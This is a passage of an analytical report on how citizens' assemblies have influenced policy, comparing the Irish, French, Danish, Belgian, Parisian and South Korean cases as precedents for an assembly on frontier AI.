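Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983. As Carolan (2017) explains in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, it committed the state to defend the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. In practice it banned almost all abortions, and only another referendum could remove it.

The assembly had 99 members chosen by lottery and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. It met for twelve weekends between October 2016 and April 2018 (Duvic-Paoli, 2022, *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens' Assemblies*). It spent five of them on abortion, and on the last, in April 2017, the members settled the issues and wording for the ballot papers and then voted in secret. Hot Press reported that 88 members voted.

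The members voted in stages. Some 87% voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full. By 56% to 44%, a margin of about ten votes, they preferred replacing or amending it to deleting it, and The Journal reported that 57% wanted the new text to leave the details to parliament. They then voted on when abortion should be lawful, and 64% favoured allowing early abortion without restriction as to reasons. Amnesty International (2017) rounded this up to a two-thirds majority. No single time limit had a majority, with 48% choosing twelve weeks, 44% choosing twenty-two weeks, and the rest wanting no limit.

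Parliament received the report on 29 June 2017 and passed it to a special committee of both houses, which had three months from its first meeting to finish. Laffoy appeared before the committee in September to explain how the assembly had worked. On 20 December the committee published its conclusions, which parliament summarised in *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017). "Simpliciter" means outright, so the committee rejected the assembly's preference for a replacement text. The Irish Times' *Oireachtas committee on Eighth Amendment publishes 40-page report* reports that the vote was 14 to 6 and that members insisted they could not compel the government to accept their advice.

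The committee also voted 12 to 5 for abortion without restriction up to twelve weeks. It reasoned that women were already taking abortion pills bought online and that a law limited to cases of rape would be hard to apply. It rejected two of the assembly's more permissive recommendations, which would have allowed later abortions for social or economic reasons and for serious but non-fatal foetal abnormalities.

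The government then returned towards the assembly's approach to the constitutional text. Its lawyers worried that deletion would leave parliament's power to legislate open to challenge, so it proposed a new clause: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." The health department published a policy paper on the planned law in March 2018, so that voters could see what would follow a yes vote. The lower house passed the amendment bill by 110 votes to 32. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved it on a turnout of 64%. The president signed the resulting act in December, less than eighteen months after the assembly's report. It allows abortion up to twelve weeks of pregnancy, with a three-day wait that the government had added.

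This is the best-known success of any citizens' assembly, but politicians still kept only some of its recommendations, changed others and dropped two. One of the six conditions that Anđelković and Tepavac set for making mini-publics a regular part of policymaking is that citizens be able to start the process, but no citizens' initiative started this one.

### Had the parties already decided?

Several smaller parties on the left already supported repeal before the assembly met. The Social Democrats welcomed the committee's twelve-week proposal as in line with a policy about to go to their party conference. The two largest parties were divided. Fine Gael, which led the government, had gone into the 2016 election promising an assembly on the subject instead of taking a position. Fianna Fáil's conference voted against repeal in October 2017, after the assembly had reported. Both parties let their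 members of parliament vote as they wished.

Public opinion had also moved. In an Irish Times poll of October 2016, before the assembly's first working weekend on abortion, about three quarters of respondents wanted to repeal the amendment, but most of them wanted abortion allowed only in cases such as rape or fatal foetal abnormality. Fewer than one in five wanted it available on request.

The parties had not agreed on a policy, but many politicians wanted a way to deal with abortion without splitting their parties, and the assembly provided one. Micheál Martin, Fianna Fáil's leader, announced in January 2018 that he would support repeal and the twelve-week limit, against the wishes of much of his party. He could point to months of evidence that others had heard and weighed.

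A referendum would probably have happened eventually without the assembly. The assembly's most likely contribution was the twelve-week rule, because it went further than polls suggested the public would accept and no government had been willing to propose it. But the committee's own hearings may have mattered as much, and nothing in the record distinguishes their effect from the assembly's.

### The same rules with other results

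The other four subjects show that the duty to reply could do little alone. Parliament set up a special committee for the assembly's climate report, and the government drew on that committee's work for its 2019 climate plan. The reports on fixed-term parliaments and on how to run referendums got no special committee and led to no referendum. The members, organisers and duty to reply were the same for all five subjects, so the different outcomes must come from the subjects and from what politicians wanted to do about them.

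An earlier Irish body, the Convention on the Constitution (2012–14), had much closer links with politicians, who made up 33 of its 100 members. The others were 66 citizens and a chair. The convention voted by 79% for same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in a referendum in May 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. The government accepted a third proposal, to hold a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, but later dropped it.

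The assembly on gender equality, which met in 2020 and 2021, is the strongest evidence that good procedure is not enough to turn recommendations into law. Parliament set it up in much the same way as its predecessor, with 99 members, a duty to respond and a special committee to follow. Its 45 recommendations included three changes to the constitution. One would have added an explicit guarantee of gender equality, but the government never put it to voters. Another would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond families based on marriage. The third would have replaced a 1937 passage on the support that a woman gives the state "by her life within the home" with an obligation on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community.

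The committee proposed wording that kept this obligation, but the government wrote its own. Under the government's text, the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another, which weakened the duty and left out care in the community. The government also proposed to protect families founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships", without defining "durable relationships". On 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44%.

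Almost all the larger parties, in government and opposition, had asked for a yes vote. They agreed more widely than they had on abortion, but the result was far worse. The rewording of the assembly's text probably contributed. FLAC, a legal aid charity, opposed the care amendment because it considered the text too weak to help carers, so the government lost people who might have campaigned for the assembly's version. But many others voted no because they disliked the phrase "durable relationships", saw no need for change or did not understand what would change. The assembly's own text on care might have lost too, since it would have raised questions about cost.

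Between 2015 and 2024, Irish voters decided six referendums on proposals that began in a citizens' assembly or convention. They accepted three (same-sex marriage, abortion and removing the offence of blasphemy) and rejected three.

### The French promise

Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate on 25 April 2019, after months of Yellow Vests protests that had begun over fuel taxes. He promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2020) contrasts the convention, which was presented to the public as a political chamber, with the British climate assembly of 2020, whose role was to inform Parliament.

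The 150 members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. The prime minister had asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The promise implied texts ready for a vote, so a committee of lawyers put the members' ideas into legal language. Members could reject any draft that seemed to misrepresent what they had meant, and they rejected five of 95.

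Taken literally, the promise committed the president to put proposals to a vote or, if they were regulations, to enact them. He could not keep all of it by himself. According to Duvic-Paoli, the environment ministry estimated that about 40% of the 149 measures needed legislation, 20% needed a budget law, 5% depended on international negotiations, and only 10% could be carried out by the executive alone. In October 2019, the prime minister told the members that the government and parliament remained as filters under the constitution. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep.

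That is mostly right, though the government could have kept more of the promise. The French constitution lets a government demand a single vote on a bill with only the amendments it accepts. Instead of writing its own bill, the government could have used this power to put the members' own texts before the National Assembly, which would still have been free to reject them.

On 29 June 2020, about a week after the last session, Macron met the members and rejected three of their proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the constitution's preamble that 76% of members had backed. *Deliberating on Climate Action* records that he committed himself to the other 146. Ministries then negotiated the details of the measures with companies, interest groups and some of the members, and parliament amended the result. Many measures ended up weaker, including the limit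 on domestic flights.

The proposed amendment to the constitution's first article came closest to the promised treatment. *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020) reports that 85% of members supported it. The National Assembly approved wording that France "guarantees" the preservation of the environment. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, replaced the verb with a weaker one, so the dispute, as in Ireland, was over a single verb that determined how much the state would be obliged to do. Both chambers have to pass identical wording before such an amendment can go to a referendum, and the government gave up in July 2021.

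### Who won the count

The Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 reflected the proposals "in a watered-down form", according to a 2026 report on French environmental law by Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers. But published counts of how many proposals were adopted vary widely.

According to Natura Sciences, the government claimed in early 2021 that 75 measures had been implemented and 71 were under way, which together covered all 146 proposals the president had not refused. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, counted 18 proposals adopted unchanged, 26 left out entirely and the rest adopted in part. The most careful count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), found that 20% of the recommendations had been implemented, 51% had been implemented in modified form and 29% had not been implemented.

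They also found that the government favoured recommendations based on incentives over those based on regulation. One would expect this from politicians who fear blame, because a subsidy spreads its cost over all taxpayers while a ban has identifiable losers. The government also favoured more detailed recommendations. This supports the decision to give members lawyers, although members may have written in most detail about measures that experts already knew how to design. Some of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention, so the members contributed ideas as well as approval.

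The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study, and a network for sharing knowledge about climate assemblies published it. Both have reasons to hope that assemblies work, yet the study's figures are far less favorable than the government's. The share of proposals that came to nothing is close to what Font and colleagues found in Spanish towns, but far more of the French proposals fell into the middle category, those that were modified.

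Much of the dispute is about the 51% of proposals counted as modified. A minister can add them to the 20% implemented as written and truthfully say that the government acted on 71% of what citizens asked for, while a disappointed member can truthfully say that 80% of the proposals were not implemented as the convention wrote them. "Modified" covers both a corrected date and a measure that has lost most of its force. The convention wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime. Parliament created an offence called ecocide, but in the lower category of *délit*, which carries shorter prison sentences and is tried without a jury. The convention also wanted to force owners to renovate badly insulated homes, but the law instead bans landlords, in stages, from letting the worst of them. A researcher could reasonably classify either result as a partial success or a defeat.

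Nobody can reliably measure the modifications' effect on emissions, though doing so would settle part of the argument. Berghmans (2024), in slides for the French think tank IDDRI, reports that experts gave each proposal a rough rating for its impact. These ratings could not show whether the whole package would reach the 40% target, so there is no baseline for calculating how much emissions reduction was lost when the proposals were modified.

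People also judged Macron against his own promise. A figure of 71% is high compared with the Bundestag's food assembly, which had none of its nine recommendations in force after two years, but Macron had promised to act "without filter" and broke that promise on four proposals out of five. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account. In Van Dijk and Lefevere's Belgian experiment, respondents likewise thought slightly less of a government that adopted half of the advice it had requested than of one that had never asked for any.

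Public hostility does not explain the dilution. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) put the same questions to the members and the general population, and found majority public support for every proposed measure but one. They also found widespread ignorance and mistrust of the convention, which many people wrongly believed to be unrepresentative. A government risks less by weakening popular proposals when few voters know or trust the body that made them. Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed the sessions, conclude that future assemblies need stronger commitments from authorities on how they will follow up proposals.

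### A second French test, on the end of life

The organisers of the next French convention, on end-of-life care, drew a different lesson. A senior representative of the council that hosted both conventions said the prime minister had asked a clear question and the members were not going to write a law. The question was whether the existing end-of-life care framework suited every situation or needed changes. The 184 members met between December 2022 and April 2023, and about 76% of those voting favoured some form of assisted dying. The most popular model, with about 40%, let patients choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia. About 28% preferred assisted suicide, with euthanasia only as an exception.

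Macron made no promise about filters, but when he received the report in April 2023 he said there would be a bill by the end of the summer. The bill came a year later and lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. A later government split the subject into two bills, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. *France / Fin de vie* (Dogansoy, 2026) reports that the Senate rejected the assisted dying bill after the Assembly had passed it twice. The Assembly then used its right to the last word. The final vote on 15 July 2026 was 291 to 241, according to Echorouk Online's *La France promulgue la loi sur l'aide à mourir*.

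The law follows the convention's second choice, rather than its most popular model, on who carries out the act. An adult may take a lethal substance in the presence of a health professional if they have a grave and incurable illness that is advanced or terminal, suffer unbearably, and can make an informed choice. The professional may administer it only if the patient physically cannot. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August with three reservations, according to La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*. One lets a whole institution refuse to take part if there is an alternative nearby.

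Macron promulgated the law that month, but patients cannot use it until the government issues the implementing decrees, which the health minister has promised for January 2027 (Blick, *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*). *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (Robillard, 2026) describes an early December draft covering the procedure from the request to the review afterwards. If a patient wants palliative care, the doctor must contact a specialist team, and if no such care is available the procedure ends. The companion law on palliative care was promulgated in May, after members of parliament had removed an enforceable right to such care. Its decrees were also still outstanding in the autumn (Boursorama, *Loi soins palliatifs*).

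The end-of-life convention, which came with a modest promise, got the legal change that most of its members wanted, though in a stricter form than their favourite model. The climate convention came with the grandest promise, but most of its proposals were altered. Prior support probably explains much of this difference. In April 2021, well before the end-of-life convention, the National Assembly backed the principle of assisted dying by 240 votes to 48, but opponents' amendments then used up the time for debate. Macron said during the 2022 campaign that he favoured moving towards the Belgian model, which permits euthanasia. The convention gave him, and a majority that probably already existed, a reason to reopen the subject. It did not unite the governing parties: the prime minister himself referred the law to the Constitutional Council, according to LCP's *Aide à mourir*, and the Republicans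 in his coalition largely opposed it.

### Four cases side by side

| Question | Link to decision-makers | Promise made | Prior party agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Ireland (2016–17) | Special parliamentary committee, then a referendum | A reply to every recommendation | Smaller left-wing parties for repeal, the two largest divided | 66.4% voted yes in 2018, and a law followed within seven months |
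| Gender equality, Ireland (2020–21) | Special parliamentary committee, then a referendum | A reply to every recommendation | Almost all larger parties for change | Government reworded two amendments, and 67.7% and 73.9% voted no in 2024 |
| Cutting emissions, France (2019–20) | Report to the president and government, whose ministries wrote the bill | Proposals passed on "without filter" | No agreed programme, and the Senate in opposition hands | 20% implemented and 51% implemented in modified form |
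| End of life, France (2022–23) | Report to the government that had asked the question | After the report, a bill by the end of summer 2023 | Governing camp mostly for, Republicans mostly against | Law in August 2026, due to apply from January 2027 |

These four cases cannot show how much a tighter link adds, because the subject, the promise and the politics all differed between them. They were also not chosen at random. Ireland and France are known for assemblies that produced results, and a list that included the British or German climate assemblies would show weaker results overall.

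Ireland's 2024 referendums show that neither a duty to reply nor agreement among the parties is enough to turn a recommendation into law, and the French law on assisted dying shows that a strong promise is not necessary. The two clearest successes both concerned a single moral question on which most of the public already wanted some change and politicians had held back because their parties were split. The French climate assembly had to find dozens of measures, each of which an industry or ministry was ready to resist, and most of its wording was lost before the measures became law. Rules for a new technology are likely to resemble the French climate package more than a vote on abortion.

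## How long influence lasts: one-off assemblies, permanent bodies and changes of government

The plan for a French law on assisted dying survived a dissolved parliament and a change of government because Macron and, probably, most of the National Assembly still wanted it. Recommendations without such backing can lose influence for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

### How influence fades

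Sometimes a politician who champions citizens' assemblies leaves office. Bärbel Bas, who supported them as president of the Bundestag, gave up the post after the February 2025 election. The Christian Democrats, who had voted against setting up the food assembly, came to lead the government. The *2025 review* counts only one mini-public at federal level that year, on taxes and public finances, and it was backed by three associations rather than parliament. The German states, meanwhile, held, completed or planned a record 15. The method still appealed to people in Germany, but it had fewer advocates in the Bundestag.

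A new government may also feel no obligation to an assembly it did not ask for. The Dutch national climate assembly finished its work in September 2025. According to Environmental Psychology Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*, it presented its recommendations on 1 December to a caretaker government, which could not start any major policy. The Dutch process had some safeguards against this. *Your voice has been heard* explains that the government must say which recommendations it will adopt or reject, and why, after which the lower house debates the reply. The 175 members stay together for another year to observe what happens, and will have a final meeting with the government and the house by December 2026.

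Most assemblies have no such arrangement and disband when their work is done. The energy jurors in New South Wales had no role in judging the government's thin reply, and when the Irish government dropped the referendum on voting at 16, no standing body of citizens could ask why. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues note in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies* that many assemblies have little or no follow-up, which also makes it hard for researchers to measure their effect.

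Public attention also shifts, and an assembly that answers a grievance has less to offer once people have forgotten the grievance. Fading memory of a lopsided election is one possible reason British Columbia's second referendum went so much worse than its first.

Advocates of assemblies often propose a permanent body as the remedy. FIDE, which helps governments set up such bodies, argues in *Permanent Citizens’ Assemblies* that permanence would address many weaknesses of earlier climate assemblies. A permanent body can keep a list of promises and replace members who tire. The longest test of the idea on technology policy, in Denmark, ended badly.

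### The Danish Board of Technology

The Danish parliament, the Folketing, set up a temporary Board of Technology in 1986 and replaced it in 1995 with an independent institution under its own act, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments. The 1995 act, reprinted in full in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), required the Board to follow technological development, assess its consequences for society and individuals, and report the results to parliament and the public to encourage debate. The Board could choose its own methods but had to favour those that involved ordinary people directly.

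A chair and ten members governed it. The responsible minister chose the chair and three members, while unions, employers, local government, research councils and other organisations nominated the rest. Members of parliament could not sit on the board. Parliament and the government could suggest subjects, but the board decided what to work on. It reported to parliament once a year, and the act did not require parliament to respond.

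The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference. *Consensus Conferences* explains that the Board chose a subject parliament would have to deal with several months later. It then assembled a panel of about 15 lay people who, according to Participedia, were chosen by lot. They spent two weekends learning the basics, writing the questions they wanted answered and choosing the experts who would answer them. The conference lasted three or four days, with the press and politicians in the audience. At the end, the panel withdrew to write a report that all its members could endorse. Before the panel presented the report, the experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011.

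In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied the conferences' effect on parliament and public debate. He surveyed members of the Folketing by post, interviewed some of them at length, and used a representative poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. He concluded that public participation helps representative institutions assess technology but does not replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to work where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. Members of parliament can report whether they knew of the conferences and found them useful, but their recollections are weak evidence that a law would have been different without the conferences. Joss's conclusion also means that a participatory body depends on politicians wanting its help.

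*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) described growing international attention to Scandinavian experience with citizens and science, particularly the Board's conferences. The Board had survived changes of government in 1993 and 2001. But on 15 November 2011, about six weeks after a centre-left government took office, the government and all the other parties in parliament agreed to raise the research reserve by 300 million kroner and to cover part of the cost by ending the Board's grant. The grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011 (about €1.4 million), so ending it paid for about 3.5% of the increase.

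Three days later the heads of Europe's other parliamentary technology assessment bodies wrote to the president of the Folketing to say they were "very surprised" and to praise the Board's leading role. The letter made no difference to the grant. *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Østergaard, 2012), the research minister's written introduction to the bill, gave two reasons for abolishing the Board: to carry out the budget deal and to open up its field of work to others. The bill's explanatory notes do not criticise anything the Board had done.

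A non-profit foundation with the same name replaced it in June 2012. The foundation kept the expertise and still organises consensus conferences, but it lost the statutory link to Danish lawmaking. It has to earn its income, mostly from outside commissions, and EPTA describes rules meant to keep its projects independent of whoever pays for them. According to Folketinget, the parliamentary committee that examined the bill welcomed the new foundation and future cooperation, on condition that this placed no specific demand on parliament's resources. Soon afterwards the foundation saw a need to build closer relations with individual committees, and it was turning to international projects such as a worldwide citizens' consultation on global warming.

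The Board lasted 25 years and outlived several governments, which is more than most assemblies can hope for. But the Danish laws that Goodin and Dryzek credit to the conferences followed those held in the late 1980s, so the Board's influence does not seem to have grown steadily over time. Its legal status did not protect it, because the Folketing voted on its funding every year and could end the grant as part of a deal about something else. Closing it also broke no promise, because no party had ever committed to answering its reports.

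### East Belgium's standing council

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, often called Ostbelgien or East Belgium, has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants but its own parliament, with powers over education and parts of health policy. A decree of 25 February 2019 created its permanent citizens' dialogue, which consists of a council and temporary citizens' assemblies. The council's 24 members, all former assembly members, choose subjects, decide the size and length of each assembly, and follow up the results. New members replace a third of the council after each assembly. A new lottery selects the members of each assembly.

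The decree requires parliament and the government to examine every recommendation at three public meetings. At the first, citizens present their proposals. Four to six weeks later, the politicians give their opinion on each proposal and say whether they might carry it out. A year after that, they report what they have done. They may refuse to carry out a recommendation, but they must justify the refusal in public.

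Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, 2024) attended the follow-up meetings for the first two assemblies and classified parliament's final response to all 45 recommendations. Two people independently coded each response.

| Final response in 2022 | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 | 8 |
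| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Already exists" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All recommendations | 14 | 31 | 45 |

These figures measure declared support, since it was too early to judge implementation. Excluding the nine proposals that politicians said already existed, 22% got full support, 50% got support with changes and 28% were refused. The equivalent figures for the French climate convention, a one-off body, were 20%, 51% and 29%. The match is partly luck, because the French figures count what the government implemented, the subjects were different, and the pandemic interrupted both Belgian assemblies. But the comparison gives no sign that a standing council and a duty to give reasons lead to more adoption.

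The eight fully supported recommendations also tended to fit reforms already under way, such as adding inclusive teaching to the compulsory training of teachers. Gebauer and colleagues could not tell whether the politicians were cherry-picking. The government responded to the proposal on nurse training with a different measure. The assembly on care wanted several training routes between which students could easily switch, because young people found the paid apprenticeships in neighbouring Germany more attractive. The government answered that it could not act without Belgium's two other language communities and feared for the quality of the training, so it suggested easier entry for people who already had a vocational qualification in care. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) lists new funding to draw young people into professions such as nursing among the model's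 results, which addresses the problem the citizens raised but is not the solution they proposed.

Many of the recommendations were refused simply because nobody had told the members what the Community had the power to do or which policies it already had, so they recommended things it could not do or was already doing. A one-off assembly would have had no chance to correct this. The council decided to give later members an information booklet and to increase the number of members.

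*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) describes further adjustments after five years and six assemblies. Few subjects had reached the 100 signatures that the decree required, so parliament abolished the threshold. It also cut the planned one to three assemblies a year to about one, because the staff and the council could not follow up several at once. Council members now meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, so they can object before a ministry changes what a proposal means. This practice developed without any amendment to the decree, which promised them only written information.

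The dialogue continued after the regional election of June 2024. The sixth assembly, on teaching emotional skills in schools, filed its recommendations that November. The records of *Ausschuss II*, a committee of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, list the third public meeting in February 2026 and the adoption of the final report on 30 March. Velghe and colleagues attribute the dialogue's survival to the decree that makes the process mandatory, and doubt that the equivalents in Brussels and Wallonia are as secure. The election was a fairly mild test, however, because the minister-president, Oliver Paasch, stayed in office and only a coalition partner changed.

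### Paris and Brussels

Paris has had a permanent citizens' assembly since October 2021, with 100 members chosen by lottery. Unusually, it can submit motions and draft decisions to the city council on anything within the city's remit. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des recommandations* (2025) reports that the second group, which sat from July 2023 to June 2024, chose one of its subjects, streets turned into gardens, and received another from the city's executive.

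In July 2024 the council adopted the assembly's citizens' bill on homelessness. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes how a working group and city officials went through 43 recommendations one by one, asking what was possible and by when, until 20 remained. The full assembly approved the text unanimously, and two members presented it to the council. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, calls this the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly.

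She founded DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, and "legislation" overstates what a city council passes. But Paris got further than most. Its members helped cut their own recommendations and then voted on what was left, knowing that the text would reach the council. In the French climate convention, ministries cut and rewrote the measures after the members had handed them over. The drawback of the Paris process is that officials had a say before the assembly voted, and nobody can tell which of the 23 missing recommendations officials merged with others and which they talked the members out of.

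The city also publishes what became of each group's proposals. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) is the second edition for the first group, so members who left years ago can still check what happened to their proposals. Anne Hidalgo, the mayor who created the assembly, did not stand in the March 2026 election. The booklets date from July 2025, so they cannot show whether the assembly has kept its powers under her successor.

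Brussels has the clearest example of an assembly that lasts, a permanent climate assembly that its regional government started in 2023. Each year a new lottery picks the members, about 100 at first, and each assembly chooses the theme of the next, according to the Scottish Parliament. Democracy Technologies reports that ministers give a first reply within months and that a small committee of members spends a year tracking what the government does.

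The first assembly dealt with housing. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report* describes a meeting a year later where two ministers, Alain Maron and Elke Van den Brandt, reported on the status of the proposals. About thirty citizens came, so even a permanent assembly loses touch with most of its members. The meeting shows that the government kept its promise to report back, but not that it changed its housing policy.

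The region then voted in June 2024 and had no full government until February 2026. BX1's *Après 613 jours de blocage, la Région bruxelloise tient enfin un accord* counts 613 days in which the outgoing ministers handled only current business. An assembly could meet then, but it could expect few new policies from the ministers it advised. Maron's party is not in the new coalition, though Van den Brandt's is, and the assembly has continued without him. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) announces that about 65 residents will meet in autumn 2026 for the fourth round, on responsible digital technology. Lack of money may be the greater danger. The coalition wants to save about a billion euros, and the regional parliament had already limited its mixed committees of residents and politicians to one new subject, largely for lack of a proper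 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Parliament will ask citizens to examine how to clean up Brussels*.

### Whether permanence buys influence

In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) claim that permanent institutions can produce more durable policy, and they cite Paris. It is too early to make that claim about a bill adopted in 2024. They also credit permanence with a result that joint drafting and the right to submit a text could explain, and a city could give both to a one-off assembly. Permanence clearly does provide continuity. Someone keeps the list of promises, organisers learn from their mistakes, and the next assembly takes place whether or not a minister wants one. Continuity can lead to influence if politicians come to expect follow-up questions, as may be happening in East Belgium, but the counts of recommendations do not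 show this yet.

*The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 articles on mini-publics about climate change and energy. It found gaps in research on how they affect justice, accountability, expertise, resources and ways of thinking. One would expect slow, lasting influence to appear in these areas, so the lack of evidence for it partly reflects a lack of studies. The paper also used interviews and an analysis of recommendations to examine how far Belgium, Ireland and Sweden had built mini-publics into their climate governance. It recommends strong links to political decision-making, political commitment, good communication, and clarity about what an assembly is for. The study chose the three countries to show a range of contexts and innovations, which is a reasonable way to find out how assemblies get built in, but it cannot show how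 much that adds to their influence.

Ireland's governments and parliament have set up a series of citizens' assemblies since 2012, each with its own subject, without creating a permanent body. The practice has continued through several elections. But Fine Gael has been in every government since 2011, so there has been no complete change of power in that time.

### Whether permanent bodies become professional or captive

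Critics of permanent bodies usually object that people who stay around politics start to behave like politicians. Rotation answers much of this objection, since the people who write recommendations in East Belgium, Paris and Brussels serve only for a limited time. It is a weaker answer for the council in East Belgium, whose members have served in earlier assemblies and deal regularly with ministers. It does not apply to the permanent staff, who know the procedure better than any citizen does.

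Capture is the more serious worry. East Belgium's parliament now has the right to have at least one subject come from its Bureau, where the party groups set the agenda. Velghe and colleagues see an advantage in this, because citizens can advise on upcoming laws, but they warn that parliament's control of the agenda needs watching. They also observed that formal rules can make citizens believe they must stay within set boundaries. Their warnings carry some weight because they have followed the dialogue since its conception and are broadly sympathetic to it. No study has yet compared the recommendations of early and late assemblies to see whether they have become tamer.

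The Danish Board was well protected against capture because it chose its own subjects and members of parliament could not sit on its board. That independence may have contributed to its end, since few politicians had a personal stake in a body they did not use or control. East Belgium is giving its politicians more reason to want the assemblies, which carries the opposite risk of capture. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026), in a research note on a possible permanent assembly, suggests that reasoned replies and citizen follow-up committees could be built in from the start, followed by continuous evaluation in the longer term. The Danish case suggests also fixing the budget for several years, so that a new majority would at least have to argue against the assembly before it could stop funding it.

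## Whether lay members can judge technical questions, and what is different about frontier AI

In Denmark's consensus conferences, small lay panels judged technical subjects. South Korea and South Australia have since put nuclear questions to groups of several hundred people, and a Canadian think tank has asked smaller assemblies about online platforms. These cases are the closest precedents for an assembly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build.

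### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017, promised to end the country's use of nuclear power, and halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, they were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. The halt caused an outcry, and Moon handed the question to a committee of nine, which organised a deliberative poll, the method that the Texas electricity companies had used.

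The committee surveyed a random sample of 20,000 people. From the 5,981 who were willing to take part, it drew 500, balanced by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors. Balancing by opinion prevents either side from being overrepresented.

Members had about a month to prepare. They received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the science and each side wrote its own case. Half the copies printed the two cases in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the figures but not the arguments. Members also had eleven video lectures, with a participation rate of 92%. In mid-October they met for three days, talked in groups of nine or ten, and questioned both sides.

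*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that 59.5% of the 471 members who voted at the end wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted to abandon it. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4.5 percentage points, so chance in who was selected does not explain the majority. But 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run, against 35.5% who wanted to keep relying on it. At least 12.7% of the members must therefore have held both majority views (59.5 + 53.2 − 100), and the real share was probably higher. Those members distinguished between finishing the reactors and relying on nuclear power in the long run, which campaigners on both sides tend to treat as one question.

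Moon accepted the result within days and asked supporters of his pledge to stop construction to do the same (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*). Local residents have monitored the building work since 2018, according to Asia Economy, and the first of the two reactors, now called Saeul 3, is complete (Patel, 2026, *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*). The members' long-term preference has had less effect. Moon ruled out new reactors, but since late 2025 regulators have let three old ones run past their original lifespans, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea clears Kori-3 and Kori-4 nuclear reactors to restart*).

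It is harder to tell how much the members learned, because the figure for the lectures measures effort rather than understanding. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean poll with the Japanese government's 2012 poll, held the year after the Fukushima accident. In Japan, studying the subject increased support for abolishing nuclear power. In Korea, it increased support both for finishing the reactors and for phasing out nuclear power. The method therefore doesn't seem to push people towards one answer. But group pressure can also change opinions, and findings differ on how closely opinion change follows the quality of the discussion.

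Many members complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, especially as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on a question. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that the process neglected the people who lived near the plant. A later Korean deliberation, on storing spent fuel at another plant, Wolseong, had the same problem. Asia Economy's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports that 81.4% of the residents consulted were in favour, but opponents called the result invalid because it excluded people in neighbouring Ulsan. According to Kim's *Ministry of Industry*, Jeong Jeong-hwa, who chaired the committee on spent fuel policy, resigned and called its public deliberation half-hearted.

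Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and concluded that deliberation works better when members can expect the authority to accept the outcome. Two cases cannot establish this, but if it is true, a firm promise to accept the outcome improves the discussion as well as the chance of adoption.

### A nuclear waste jury that split

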